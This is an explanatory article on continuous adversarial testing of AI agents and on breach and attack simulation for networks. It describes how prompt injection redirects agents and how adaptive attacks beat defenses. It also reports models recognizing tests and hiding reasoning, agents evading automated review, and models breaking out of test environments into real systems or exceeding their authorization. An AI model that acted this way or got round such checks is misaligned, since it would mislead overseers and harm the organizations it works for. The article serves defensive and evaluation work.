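# Continuous adversarial testing of AI agent safeguards in working organizations

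## AI agents, their safeguards and simulated attacks

Continuous adversarial testing of AI agents means repeatedly attacking an agent, with permission and with harmless goals, while an organization has it in daily use. The tests check whether the safeguards around the agent still work. The idea comes from computer security, where the US government was already sending teams to break into its own computers in the 1970s. The better-known kind of AI safety test is done before customers or employees use the system.

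### Agents and deployments

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, data and permissions, so that it can take actions as well as write text. A chatbot can explain the refund policy to a customer whose refund is late, but an agent can also look up the payment and send the money. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that the term has no settled definition, but its working description is similar.

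An agent runs in a loop. A program around the model, called the harness, gives the model a task and some text. The model responds with a request to use a tool, and the harness carries out the request and returns the result as more text. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. What the agent can do therefore depends on which tools the harness offers and what those tools are allowed to access.

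A deployment is the whole working system in one organization: the model, its instructions, tools, permissions and data, the safeguards, and the people around it. Two deployments of the same model can differ enormously in how easily an attacker succeeds. *AI agent governance* (2026), an article by the software vendor WorkOS, cites Anthropic's published test results for its model Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, attackers who adapted their attempts did not succeed in 200 attempts. In an environment where the same model operated a graphical interface, 17.8 percent of single attempts succeeded, and the success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6 percent. WorkOS attributes the whole difference to the actions available to the model. That explanation is probably too simple, since the two environments also differ in what the model sees and has to do.

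A hypothetical insurer uses an agent to read customers' emails and attachments, look up policies and claims in the company's records, draft replies and issue refunds of up to £50. Larger refunds go to a supervisor, and a clerk checks each draft before sending it. This agent is ordinary, yet it handles strangers' text, private records and money in the same loop.

### Prompt injection

The characteristic attack on such a system is prompt injection, an attempt to redirect a model with instructions planted in the text it reads. David C gives a harmless example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A recruiter uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements, and one candidate hides an instruction in their CV to approve it for interview. If the model follows the instruction, the candidate has carried out an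 indirect prompt injection, because the instruction arrived in a document and the candidate never had access to the system. The injection would be direct if someone using the system typed the same instruction into it.

For the insurer the indirect kind is the everyday worry, because anybody can send it an email.

Prompt injection is hard to eliminate. Programmers can reliably prevent the older attack in which someone enters database commands into a web form, because a database can keep commands separate from data. A language model predicts what comes next in a single stream of text, and nothing in that process marks which passages are instructions and which are data. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be completely fixed, and that designers should treat the model as "inherently confusable" and plan for the times when it confuses data with instructions.

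### Layers of safeguards

A safeguard is anything meant to prevent, detect or limit harmful actions by an agent. Since each kind has known holes, organizations stack several.

The innermost layer is resistance trained into the model. Developers show the model attacks during training, and many teach it an order of priority in which the developer's rules outrank the user's request and both outrank text in a web page or an email. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most of the attempts the company knows of to make ChatGPT pass secrets to a third party fail because the model refuses. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gives Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5. No attacks succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 percent,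 compared with 5.5 percent for the earlier Opus 4.8. In September 2026 Anthropic described another model, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust yet on an external benchmark of indirect injection.

But training only makes the model likely to respect the rank of each passage. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, a paper from the AI search company Perplexity, explain that the harness labels each passage with its rank and then flattens everything into a single sequence. The model has learned to respect the labels, but its architecture doesn't enforce them, and a passage's tone or position can outweigh its label. Repeated attempts also help the attacker. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports a success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 of roughly 0.1 percent for a single attempt and 5 to 6 percent after 100 adaptive ones, and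 the second figure is the relevant one if an attacker can send the insurer a hundred emails.

Filters can screen both what a model reads and what it writes. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes both kinds for its Gemini assistant. Classifiers check emails and files for malicious instructions before the model uses them, and other software removes suspicious links from the answer. Filters are good at catching crude or familiar attacks in bulk, but they do badly against text that reads like ordinary office mail. OpenAI reproduces a 2025 attack that posed as a routine message about a company restructuring and worked half the time in testing, and adds that filters do not usually catch attacks this well developed. Detecting one is about as hard as detecting a lie, and the filter often lacks the context needed to do it.

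Filters also raise false alarms. Suppose the insurer receives 100,000 emails, 10 of which carry an attack, and its filter catches 90 percent of attacks but wrongly flags 1 percent of legitimate emails. It will flag 9 attacks and about 1,000 legitimate emails, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged emails is an attack. These numbers are invented, but Li and colleagues identify this base-rate problem as a major obstacle to using such detectors. If the insurer discards every flagged email, it ignores about 1,000 customers, but if it loosens the filter, more attacks get through.

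Ordinary code outside the model enforces limits on tools and permissions. The insurer's payment system can reject any refund above £50 whatever the model writes. Other limits include lists of permitted tools, caps on how often an agent may perform a sensitive operation, and environments with no access to the open internet. Attackers will sometimes trick the model, but these limits restrict what the trick can achieve. OpenAI compares the agent to a human customer-service worker whose employer caps refunds because it expects customers to fool the worker sometimes.

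An agent is especially dangerous when it can read private data, take in untrusted content and communicate externally. The Frontier Model Forum relays a proposed rule of thumb that no agent should have all three abilities. The insurer's agent has the first two, and whether it has the third depends on how carefully the clerk reads the drafts.

Hard limits fail mostly because they are too generous. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom co-wrote, includes a scenario about a purchasing agent. To reduce friction, the organization gives the agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only on the day it goes live. An attacker later compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains all of that access. Even a well-set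 limit allows abuse below it. A £50 cap on each refund doesn't prevent forty improper refunds of £49 unless somebody has also capped the total.

Human approval means that a person must accept an agent's proposed action before the agent carries it out. This can stop an action that is obviously wrong and hard to undo, if the person understands the request and is paying attention. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved about 93 percent of permission requests. That figure alone does not prove carelessness, since most of the requests were presumably fine, but the company also reports that people pay less attention to each request as they see more of them. It responded partly by tightening the hard limits, which made many requests unnecessary and cut their number by 84 percent. The Frontier Model Forum worries that when people approve requests without checking them, they create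 an illusion of oversight. The insurer's clerk may also see a draft that looks normal without seeing the text in an attachment that shaped it.

The last layer is monitoring and response, which means logging what the agent does, detecting problems, and then pausing the agent, withdrawing its permissions or reversing its actions. David C suggests logging the model's full input and output along with its use of tools, and watching for failed tool calls, because an attacker usually has to refine an attack and the early failures may be visible. Monitoring can catch attacks that every other layer missed, but sometimes too late to undo the harm. A company can recover a refund but not a leaked medical record. The log may also show nothing unusual, because a hijacked agent acts under its own trusted identity and its actions may all be authorized and successful. Agents can also work faster than the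 people monitoring them.

### The vocabulary of attack

A simulated attack is an authorized attempt to make a system fail as a real attacker would, but with a harmless goal. A tester at the insurer might send an email containing an instruction to include a meaningless code word in the reply. If the code word appears in the agent's draft, the agent has followed an outsider's instruction, but no customer has been harmed.

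A penetration test is an authorized attempt to break into a particular system, usually within a fixed period and with the knowledge of the organization's defenders. A red team is a group authorized to act as attackers against an organization or system to find its weaknesses. In traditional security, a red team has fewer restrictions than penetration testers. It may deceive employees, and the defenders typically get no warning. AI developers use "red team" more loosely, often for anyone who tries to make a model misbehave, even when there is no organization around the model to attack.

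The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that reach their goal. The rate means little without the rule for judging success, the number of tries each attack gets, and who designed the attacks. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from CAISI, a US government center for AI standards, shows how much these choices matter. The center gave an agent legitimate tasks, placed malicious instructions in data the agent would encounter, and counted a success whenever the agent carried out the attacker's task. Across five of the attacker's tasks, the average success rate was 57 percent with one try each and 80 percent with 25. In another comparison, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time, while the strongest new attack, which a red team had developed against that specific model, succeeded 81 percent of the time. The model was a version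 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, so these rates are out of date, but success rates still depend on the number of tries and on whether attacks are tailored to the model.

### When, where and how often

Descriptions of tests tend to run together three separate questions.

Tests differ in whether they happen before or after release. Release can mean the date a developer publishes a model or the date, perhaps months later, when an insurer switches on an agent built around it. A test between those dates comes after the model's release but before the agent's. For a deployment, the relevant date is the agent's release.

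Tests also differ in where they run. A laboratory test uses simulated tools and data that belong to no particular organization. A replica copies one organization's deployment but uses invented data and accounts, so testers can attack it without touching the real one. Tests can also run on the live deployment, which real customers use. In principle, tests in any of these places can run at any frequency.

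| Test | When | Where | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark run on a new model | Before release | Laboratory | Typically once per model version |
| Yearly penetration test | After release | Usually the live deployment | Once a year |
| Nightly attacks on a copy of the insurer's system | After release | Replica | Every night |
| Planted test email in the insurer's real inbox | After release | Live deployment | Whenever the insurer chooses, perhaps only once |

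Continuous testing means repeating simulated attacks on a schedule or after every relevant change. The nightly test on a replica is therefore continuous, even though it never touches a real customer. The replica may lack recent changes to the live system, such as a permission that somebody widened last Tuesday. A single planted email is a live test that goes through the real permissions and the real clerk, but it covers only one attack on one day, and the presence of real customers limits what a tester can safely try. For ordinary computer networks, software known as breach and attack simulation already handles the repetitive part of this work.

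The reason to repeat tests is that deployments change. The developer replaces the model, or an employee connects a new data source. Anthropic points out that a tool hosted by another company can change its behavior at any time after the customer has approved it. A benchmark result from the spring may therefore not apply to the system in use by autumn.

Testing also differs from monitoring, although vendors and guidance call both "continuous." Monitoring depends on real attacks, so the insurer can't tell from a month without alarms whether nobody attacked or its alarms missed an attack. A tester who plants an attack knows when it went in and can check whether anyone noticed. But monitoring can catch attacks that no tester thought of. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore ask operators to monitor the agent's behavior constantly and to run regular penetration tests and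 red-team exercises against it.

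## What a pre-release evaluation shows

A pre-release evaluation tests a model or an agent before anyone relies on it, usually in a laboratory. An insurer choosing a model for its email agent may have little evidence about security beyond such an evaluation and the vendor's promises.

### A competition to hijack agents

The security firm Gray Swan hosted the best-documented recent test of resistance to prompt injection, a public competition sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* summarizes the competition, and the paper *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) contains the data.

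The targets were 13 models from developers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Each model worked as an agent in simulated settings, where it called tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. Attackers placed text in the material the agent processed during its task and had to cause a specified harmful action. The two main rounds included 37 such actions. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, the harmful actions in this series of competitions include leaking private data, destroying data and making unintended payments.

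The attackers were 464 members of the public who worked through a web page. They saw the agent's response to each attempt immediately, so they could revise an attack and try again. The paper reports 271,588 attempts, excluding duplicates, or about 585 per participant. Participants submitted 67,634 attacks for judging, and 8,648 of those made the agent misbehave as specified.

Those successes are 3.2 percent of the attempts and 12.8 percent of the submissions, and either figure could accurately be reported as the success rate. Participants found at least one successful attack against every model. The models differed sharply in how many attacks worked, and more capable models were not consistently more resistant. The organizers switched off extended reasoning in most of the models, to be fair to those that lack it, so an agent that reasons at length before acting might do better or worse than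 these results suggest.

Most of these models were already public, so the competition came too late to affect their release. But the results are still pre-release evidence for an insurer that has not yet switched on its agent. Gray Swan has since repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026.

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the company's tests of the model, reports results from a related benchmark. TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site, reports that Anthropic developed the benchmark with Gray Swan, CAISI and the UK institute. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks chosen because they work in many situations. The 15-attempt rates given earlier, 2.0 percent for Opus 5 and 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8, come from this benchmark. Single attempts succeeded 0.2 percent of the time against Opus 5 and 0.5 percent against Opus 4.8.

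If every attempt on Opus 5 had the same independent 0.2 percent chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 3 percent of the time. The reported figure is lower, which suggests that a few attacks or scenarios work repeatedly and most never work. The average could therefore understate the risk for an insurer whose daily work resembles one of the vulnerable scenarios.

### From a good result to a safe agent

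Suppose the insurer reads the 2.0 percent figure and concludes that an agent built on Opus 5 will be safe in use. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The tested system matches the deployed one.
2. The tested attacks represent real attackers.
3. The agent behaves the same when tested as in use.
4. The result stays valid over time.

The benchmark score can be accurate even if one of these assumptions is false, but it would be much weaker evidence about the insurer's agent. The insurer may connect tools that the benchmark never included, or the developer may update the model a month later. No model developer can rule those problems out for a customer. Researchers have published a good deal on two questions about the test itself: whether the attacks are realistic and whether the agent behaves normally under test.

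### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Many evaluations use a fixed attack set, a collection of malicious texts that evaluators reuse on each new model. This takes little effort and gives every model the same test. But the texts usually became well known because they worked against an earlier model, and developers have had time to train against them.

An adaptive attacker studies how a particular defense responds and revises the attack accordingly. Since the nineteenth century, security researchers have generally assumed that attackers know how a defense works, because a defense that fails once somebody understands it is a poor one.

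The hijacking tests that CAISI published in January 2025 are an early example with language models. The tested model had resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, but attacks written for it raised the success rate from 11 to 81 percent. The red teamers developed the new attacks on some of the tasks in a simulated office and measured them on the others, so they had not simply fitted the attacks to the test questions. The attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and workplace-chat settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the target organization.

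Google DeepMind ran a more detailed comparison, reported in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave the Gemini model simulated email and calendar tools, along with invented conversations that contained a private detail such as a passport number. The user asked for a summary of an email or calendar invitation that contained the attack. An attack succeeded only if Gemini used a tool in a way that would send the private detail to the attacker, who did not know it in advance. Writing out the command as text did not count. The researchers tuned each attack on one group of conversations and scored it on another, so it had to work on conversations not used for tuning.

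Three automated methods produced the attacks. Against Gemini 2.0 with no defenses, at least one method succeeded in more than 70 percent of the test conversations in every scenario, and a highly successful attack cost less than $10 to create.

The team then added eight defenses, one at a time. For each combination of defense and attack method, it first tried attacks developed against the undefended model, then adaptive attacks, developed with the defense in place. The adaptive attacks did at least as well as the earlier ones in 16 of the 24 combinations. This is good evidence for adaptive testing, but the earlier attacks did better in the other eight. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defenses gave the attacking software poor feedback, which weakened its search without making the model more secure. An evaluator who tried only adaptive attacks would have overrated the defense in those eight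 cases. It is safer to run both kinds and report the worse result for the defense.

Google trained the next version, Gemini 2.5, on attacks from this research. Shi and colleagues first tested it with 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. The success rate was 92 percent on the old model and 18 percent on the new one, which looks like a large improvement. They then developed new attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself, with these success rates:

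| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (rewrites attacks in ordinary language) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic (revises attacks using a second model's advice) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search (adds random text) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The training lowered attack success rates by an average of 47 percentage points, and attacks using random text almost stopped working. But the best ordinary-language attack on the calendar still succeeded nearly every time, and nothing in the fixed test indicated this. The absence of the calendar tool from the training data may partly explain the result, although the other two methods did much worse there too.

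A simple warning against revealing private information still worked under adaptive attack, cutting the 94.6 percent rate to 6.2 percent. But the warning can also block legitimate sharing, because users sometimes want an agent to share private information with someone they trust, and the insurer's agent sends policy details to customers all day. The evaluation tested the model alone, without the other safeguards in Google's products.

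In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users themselves to get forbidden output from a model). The originally reported success rates for attackers were near zero for most of the defenses. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked the defenses with several kinds of software and an online competition of more than 500 people, and reached success rates above 90 percent against most of them.

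Two of the defenses change the text around the user's request to keep the model focused on it. A standard set of fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1 percent of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. Against a model trained to resist injection, fixed attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time and adaptive attacks 96 percent. Three of four filters let through more than 90 percent of adaptive attacks, and the fourth let through 71 percent.

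A defense called MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's real request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action again. Attacking software with full knowledge of how MELON worked beat it 95 percent of the time, and the same software with no information about MELON still succeeded 76 percent of the time. Keeping the design secret therefore helped only a little.

People also found attacks that the software missed. On a selected group of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. A defense can therefore survive an automated test and still have weaknesses that somebody will find. The result does not show that a typical person attacks better than the software, because it compares a crowd with one program.

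The figures above 90 percent are poor estimates of how often real attacks succeed, because the attackers in these studies had generous conditions. Nasr and colleagues put no tight limit on computing power, chose the attack they thought most likely to beat each defense, and let their attack software see how suspicious a filter rated each attempt. A fraudster writing to the insurer might see only a polite reply two days later.

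But attackers can do much of their practice on a publicly available model and send the insurer only the finished attack. CAISI reports that some families of attacks from the Gray Swan competition worked across many models and scenarios, and that attacks that beat the more resistant models were especially likely to beat the weaker ones. Results from fixed sets are probably a fair guide to attackers who copy known techniques, but adaptive results are a better guide to patient attackers with something to gain. An organization that pays out money should expect some patient attackers.

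The newest models are much harder to attack than those in the 2025 studies, but adaptive attacks still seem to succeed more often than fixed ones. Opus 4.8 failed on 0.5 percent of single attempts in the benchmark of 1,130 fixed attacks. Gray Swan's Shade, a tool that adapts its attacks, succeeded on 7.03 percent of single attempts against the same model in a coding environment, and on 2.09 percent with additional safeguards, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. The 7.03 percent rate is about 14 times the benchmark rate, though the comparison is rough because the two tests used different scenarios.

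OpenAI's recent results also depend heavily on the kind of attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers tests that OpenAI updated in August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 percent of direct attacks from GPT-Red, the company's automated attacker, and on 3.77 percent of indirect attacks. These rates come from OpenAI's test environments and do not give the probability of a breach at a customer.

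A test can also miss an entire route into the system. In September 2026 Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection evaluation in the document. Its summary also disclosed that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that this weakness concerns text that users paste in, while resistance to attacks through web pages and tools improved. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, also lists pasted text among the differences from Opus 5. An insurer whose clerks copy customers' letters into the agent's chat window would need to know about this weakness, but could not have learned of it from the model's excellent scores on web page attacks.

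Public challenges have a similar limit. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about prompt injection, discussed one in which about 6,000 attempts failed. He accepted that developers' training makes attacks much harder, but advised against deploying an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through. The targets in Gray Swan's latest competition are closer to everyday use, though. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the competition as a three-week bounty for attacks on the harnesses of agents in real products.

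### When an agent recognizes a test

An agent may also behave differently because it recognizes that the situation looks like a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Simulated workplaces tend to be a little odd. An inbox might hold only six emails, one of them containing a password for no obvious reason, and a model trained on a lot of writing about AI may notice such signs.

An agent might treat a suspicious email more carefully when the situation resembles a test, which would make the result too favorable. It might also follow the malicious instruction because nothing in an obvious simulation seems worth protecting, which would make the result too harsh. Developers worry mostly about results that are too favorable, since those lead them to release an unsafe agent.

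Plenty of evidence now shows that models sometimes recognize tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming," the company's term for a model's written reasoning about how somebody will grade or reward it. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI expanded its discussion of limitations to say that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider this absence together with the findings on evaluation awareness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 has a section on similar reasoning, which it calls "verbalized grader awareness."

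Counting such remarks gives only a minimum, because a model can respond to signs of a test without writing anything about them. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

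Suppose an attack would succeed 3 percent of the time in ordinary use, and the agent resists every attack when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 30 percent of the test scenarios, the measured success rate will be 2.1 percent, which understates the risk, but not disastrously. If it recognizes 95 percent, the measured rate will be 0.15 percent, and the agent will look twenty times safer than it is. These numbers are invented, and real agents will not switch so neatly between two kinds of behavior, but the example shows why an evaluator needs to know how often the agent recognizes a test, as well as whether it ever does.

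Tests built from a company's own work should be harder for an agent to recognize as tests than invented ones. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, by the analyst firm Futurum Group, describes how OpenAI simulated deployment of its coding agent, Codex, across more than 54,000 internal tasks. GPT-6 Astra produced roughly half as many warnings of serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. It never tried to get around Codex's automatic review of its actions, compared with 5 percent for Sol. However, the simulation looked mainly at what the agent did on its own initiative, and adding a planted malicious email could make the test easier to recognize again.

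Nobody seems to regard the problem as solved. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, urged the US government's standards agency to support new methods for dealing with evaluation awareness in agents. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the company added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents to its tests, and that the tests still have limits.

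For prompt injection, the evidence that fixed attacks understate the risk is stronger than the evidence that models behave differently when tested. Several studies have measured how much success rates rise when attackers adapt. Models do sometimes recognize tests, but it is much less certain how much this changes their response to a malicious email, and the effect could change with each new model.

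### The case for testing before release

A bad result from a pre-release evaluation needs less supporting evidence than a good one. If an agent sends a passport number to a simulated attacker, at least one attack works against it, and the risk is greater if real attackers are more skilled. If the agent recognized that it was being tested, that would more likely have hidden the failure than caused it. The insurer would know which failure to check for, though it would still have to find out whether its own permissions allow it.

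Evaluators can also repeat these tests to compare models. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 can be compared on the same 28 scenarios, which would be difficult in two companies' live systems with different tools and attackers. Even a fixed set of scenarios is useful for this, although the comparison doesn't measure absolute safety. Once every model passes a test, it no longer shows which model is better. Anthropic's current benchmark replaced an older one on which Claude models had come close to a perfect score. Developers also report different measures, so their results often can't be compared.

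Some abilities are too dangerous to test near customers, so developers should check for them before, for example, an insurer connects the model to its claims database. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI assessed whether it met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model can meet that threshold by finding previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and building working attacks on them without human help.

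Laboratories sometimes fail to contain such tests. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* then described three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during testing. These incidents are a reason to isolate tests better, but hardly a reason to wait until after release to find out about such abilities.

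OpenAI also turned the Hugging Face incident into a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what its instructions authorize. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Because the test was inspired by a single incident, Astra's result doesn't rule out other kinds of overreach, but the difference between the models is large enough to be informative.

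Finally, a developer that finds a serious fault before release can hold the model back while working on the problem. A test after release could find the same fault, but the developer would then have to withdraw the model from customers' systems that depended on it.

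## Breach and attack simulation on ordinary computer networks

Breach and attack simulation (BAS) is software that repeatedly runs known attack techniques against an organization's own systems and records which security controls respond. These controls, which are the network equivalent of an agent's safeguards, include firewalls, email filters, programs that watch laptops for malicious activity, and rules that raise an alert when a suspicious pattern appears in the logs. Companies used BAS for years before they had AI agents to test, and it is the closest precedent for attacking those agents continuously.

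### Four kinds of security test

BAS is easy to confuse with three older kinds of test. They differ mainly in what the organization wants to find out.

| Test | What the organization wants to know | Who or what does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | Which of our machines have known flaws? | Software that checks each machine against a list of flaws |
| Penetration test | How far could a skilled attacker get into this system? | People, usually for a week or two |
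| Red-team exercise | Would our defenders notice and stop a determined attacker? | People working in secret |
| BAS | Do our controls still respond to attacks we already know about? | Software running on a schedule |

If one of the insurer's servers lacks a security update, a vulnerability scan will report the missing update, but not whether an attacker could reach the server or whether anybody would notice an attack. A scan can also find nothing when there is a real danger, because a thief who logs in with an employee's stolen password can copy the claims database without exploiting a software flaw. BAS can imitate the copying and check whether an alert follows.

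Another common test, which *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025) calls an internal network test, falls between a scan and a red-team exercise. The testers start inside the company's network, as if an attacker had already got in, and try to gain the highest permissions there while finding as many weaknesses as they can. Security companies often call this an "assumed breach simulation," but it isn't BAS. Happe and Cito (2026), in a later report with the same title, point out that only the attacker is simulated, and people carry out real hacking operations against the live network. They add that organizations don't do this regularly because it costs too much.

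Some regulators require banks to undergo red-team exercises modeled on their likely attackers, but even those exercises have long gaps between them. Schneider's IBM explainer *What is breach and attack simulation?* presents BAS as a way to keep testing between hands-on tests.

### Where BAS came from

In 2013 MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, began cataloguing what attackers do once they are inside a network. It published the catalogue, called ATT&CK, in 2015. ATT&CK sorts this behavior into tactics, which are goals such as getting stolen data out of the network, and techniques, which are ways of reaching those goals. The 2025 edition of *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* counts 14 tactics and notes that ATT&CK is a classification, though it is often mistaken for a method of testing. Someone still has to turn each entry into an action that a computer can perform.

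MITRE did some of that work itself with CALDERA, free software that directs simulated attacks on many machines from a central server. CALDERA takes some of its attacks from Atomic Red Team, a public library of small tests labeled by ATT&CK technique. *WiP: Deception-in-Depth Using Multiple Layers of Deception* (2024) recommends tools like these to organizations that can't afford a professional red team.

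The first commercial vendors, including AttackIQ, Picus Security and SafeBreach, started between 2013 and 2015, at about the same time as ATT&CK. They started independently of the catalogue, but it gave them a shared vocabulary, and commercial platforms now often label their attacks with its identifiers. The market-research firm Gartner then named the category. SafeBreach's *What are Breach and Attack Simulation Technologies?* quotes Gartner as saying it took an interest because simulated attacks could reveal gaps, guide new spending and verify that existing controls work.

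Sources still disagree about what counts as BAS. Schneider lists the company XM Cyber as a BAS provider, while *COHORT* (2026), a research paper on hardening networks, puts it in a related group of products that map the paths an attacker could take.

### One test cycle

A cycle starts when someone chooses a technique or series of techniques from the product's library. According to Schneider, a customer can also choose to simulate the habits of a particular criminal or state-backed group known to attack its industry.

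The software then runs a harmless version of the attack. Small programs installed on several of the organization's computers act as the attacker and the victim. Schneider calls them "virtual agents," but they are not AI agents. To imitate data theft, one program might send a file of invented customer records to a server that the testers control. The software can also start with valid passwords and knowledge of the network, which lets it imitate a dishonest employee as well as an outsider.

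Longer attacks are harder to automate because each step depends on the one before. For example, a step that uses a stolen password can't work if the previous step failed to find one. In *Automated Repeatable Adversary Threat Emulation with Effects Language (EL)* (2025), the software checks an action's preconditions immediately before carrying it out, because a live network is too unpredictable to assume that conditions haven't changed.

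Next comes the comparison with the logs. Because the attack runs on real machines, those machines produce real records of it, and the organization's monitoring system should pick them up. The software looks for the records and alerts that match its own actions, and gives each attempt one of four results:

- Blocked: a control stopped the action.
- Detected: the action went through, but an alert told the defenders about it.
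- Logged: the action went through and left a record, but no alert.
- Missed: the action went through and left no useful record.

The defenders' next step depends on the category. If an attack was logged, they already have the information and need to write or repair an alert. If it was missed, they may need to start collecting a new kind of record. A firewall that blocks an attack without alerting anyone leaves the attacker free to try another route, so a careful team also notes whether a blocked attempt raised an alert.

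The team fixes the control, then runs the same attack again to check whether the fix works. A fix can also disrupt legitimate work. For example, an insurer could stop all data theft by disconnecting its servers, but its staff could no longer use them. *COHORT* counts a change as successful if the same attack makes less progress on the modified network and legitimate work continues. The paper applies this test to data theft, ransomware and two other kinds of attack. Its system also proposes the network changes, which commercial platforms do not yet do, according to the paper.

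### An alert that stops working

To detect bulk copying, the insurer's servers record how much data each account sends, and a rule notifies the security team when an account sends far more than usual. Every night, BAS copies 5,000 invented claims records to a test server. For three months the result has been "detected."

An engineer updates the software that collects the logs. The new version slightly changes the name of the field that records the amount of data. The alert rule still searches for the old name, so it never fires. The security team's screen shows the rule as active, and no error message appears.

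On Wednesday morning the BAS result is "logged." An analyst finds the record of the copying, notices the new name, corrects the rule and runs the attack again. The result returns to "detected." The analyst then searches for other rules that use the old name and finds two that the nightly tests would not have covered.

If the insurer relied on a yearly penetration test that happened to include bulk copying, a fault that appeared at a random time would go undetected for six months on average. With a nightly test, the average is about half a day.

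The repair could still have gone wrong if a hurried analyst had written a rule that recognizes only the 5,000 invented records. The nightly result would have returned to "detected," but a thief copying real records would have gone unnoticed.

### Objections to BAS

One objection to BAS is that it only repeats known attacks. *COHORT* describes the commercial platforms as replaying curated playbooks, and a company that passes every test in the library has learned little about attacks outside it.

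The usual reply is that real attackers mostly use old methods, and recent evidence supports this. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports on a November warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but said that none of the weaknesses involved were new. The attackers were exploiting familiar faults faster and more cheaply. A nightly test for familiar faults is a sensible defense against such attacks, although it does nothing about an attacker who finds an original way in.

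A second objection is that security products may respond differently to the harmless versions than to real attacks. Real ransomware encrypts a company's files, while the simulated kind might encrypt a folder of dummy files. A product that detects ransomware by a particular piece of malicious code could miss a simulation that leaves that code out. The test would then record a failure even though the product would have blocked the real attack. A product could also pass the test because it detects the simulation itself, which wouldn't show that it can stop real ransomware.

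Vendors of breach and attack simulation (BAS) reply that their attacks actually cross the network and encounter its security controls. SafeBreach advertises thousands of attacks that run repeatedly on live systems without risk to data or users. But the steps that are safe to run everywhere are the furthest removed from those that do the damage. So BAS provides more convincing evidence about whether data can leave the company's network than about whether the company would survive a ransomware attack.

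*SAIBERSOC* (2020) describes another way around the problem. Its system takes recorded network traffic from attacks, adapts it to look as if it involves the organization's own machines, and mixes it into the traffic that the security team monitors. The system attacks no machines, so nothing can break. However, this method tests only the monitoring of network traffic, not whether a control on a laptop or server would have blocked the attack.

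The third objection is that most figures on the benefits of BAS come from vendors or from market research that vendors quote. Schneider gives several. Gartner credits BAS with uncovering up to 30 to 50 percent more vulnerabilities than traditional assessment tools. The Ponemon Institute found 37 percent fewer false alarms at organizations using "advanced threat detection tools such as BAS." In a survey by the Enterprise Strategy Group, 68 percent of organizations that combined BAS with software that automates incident response reported faster responses.

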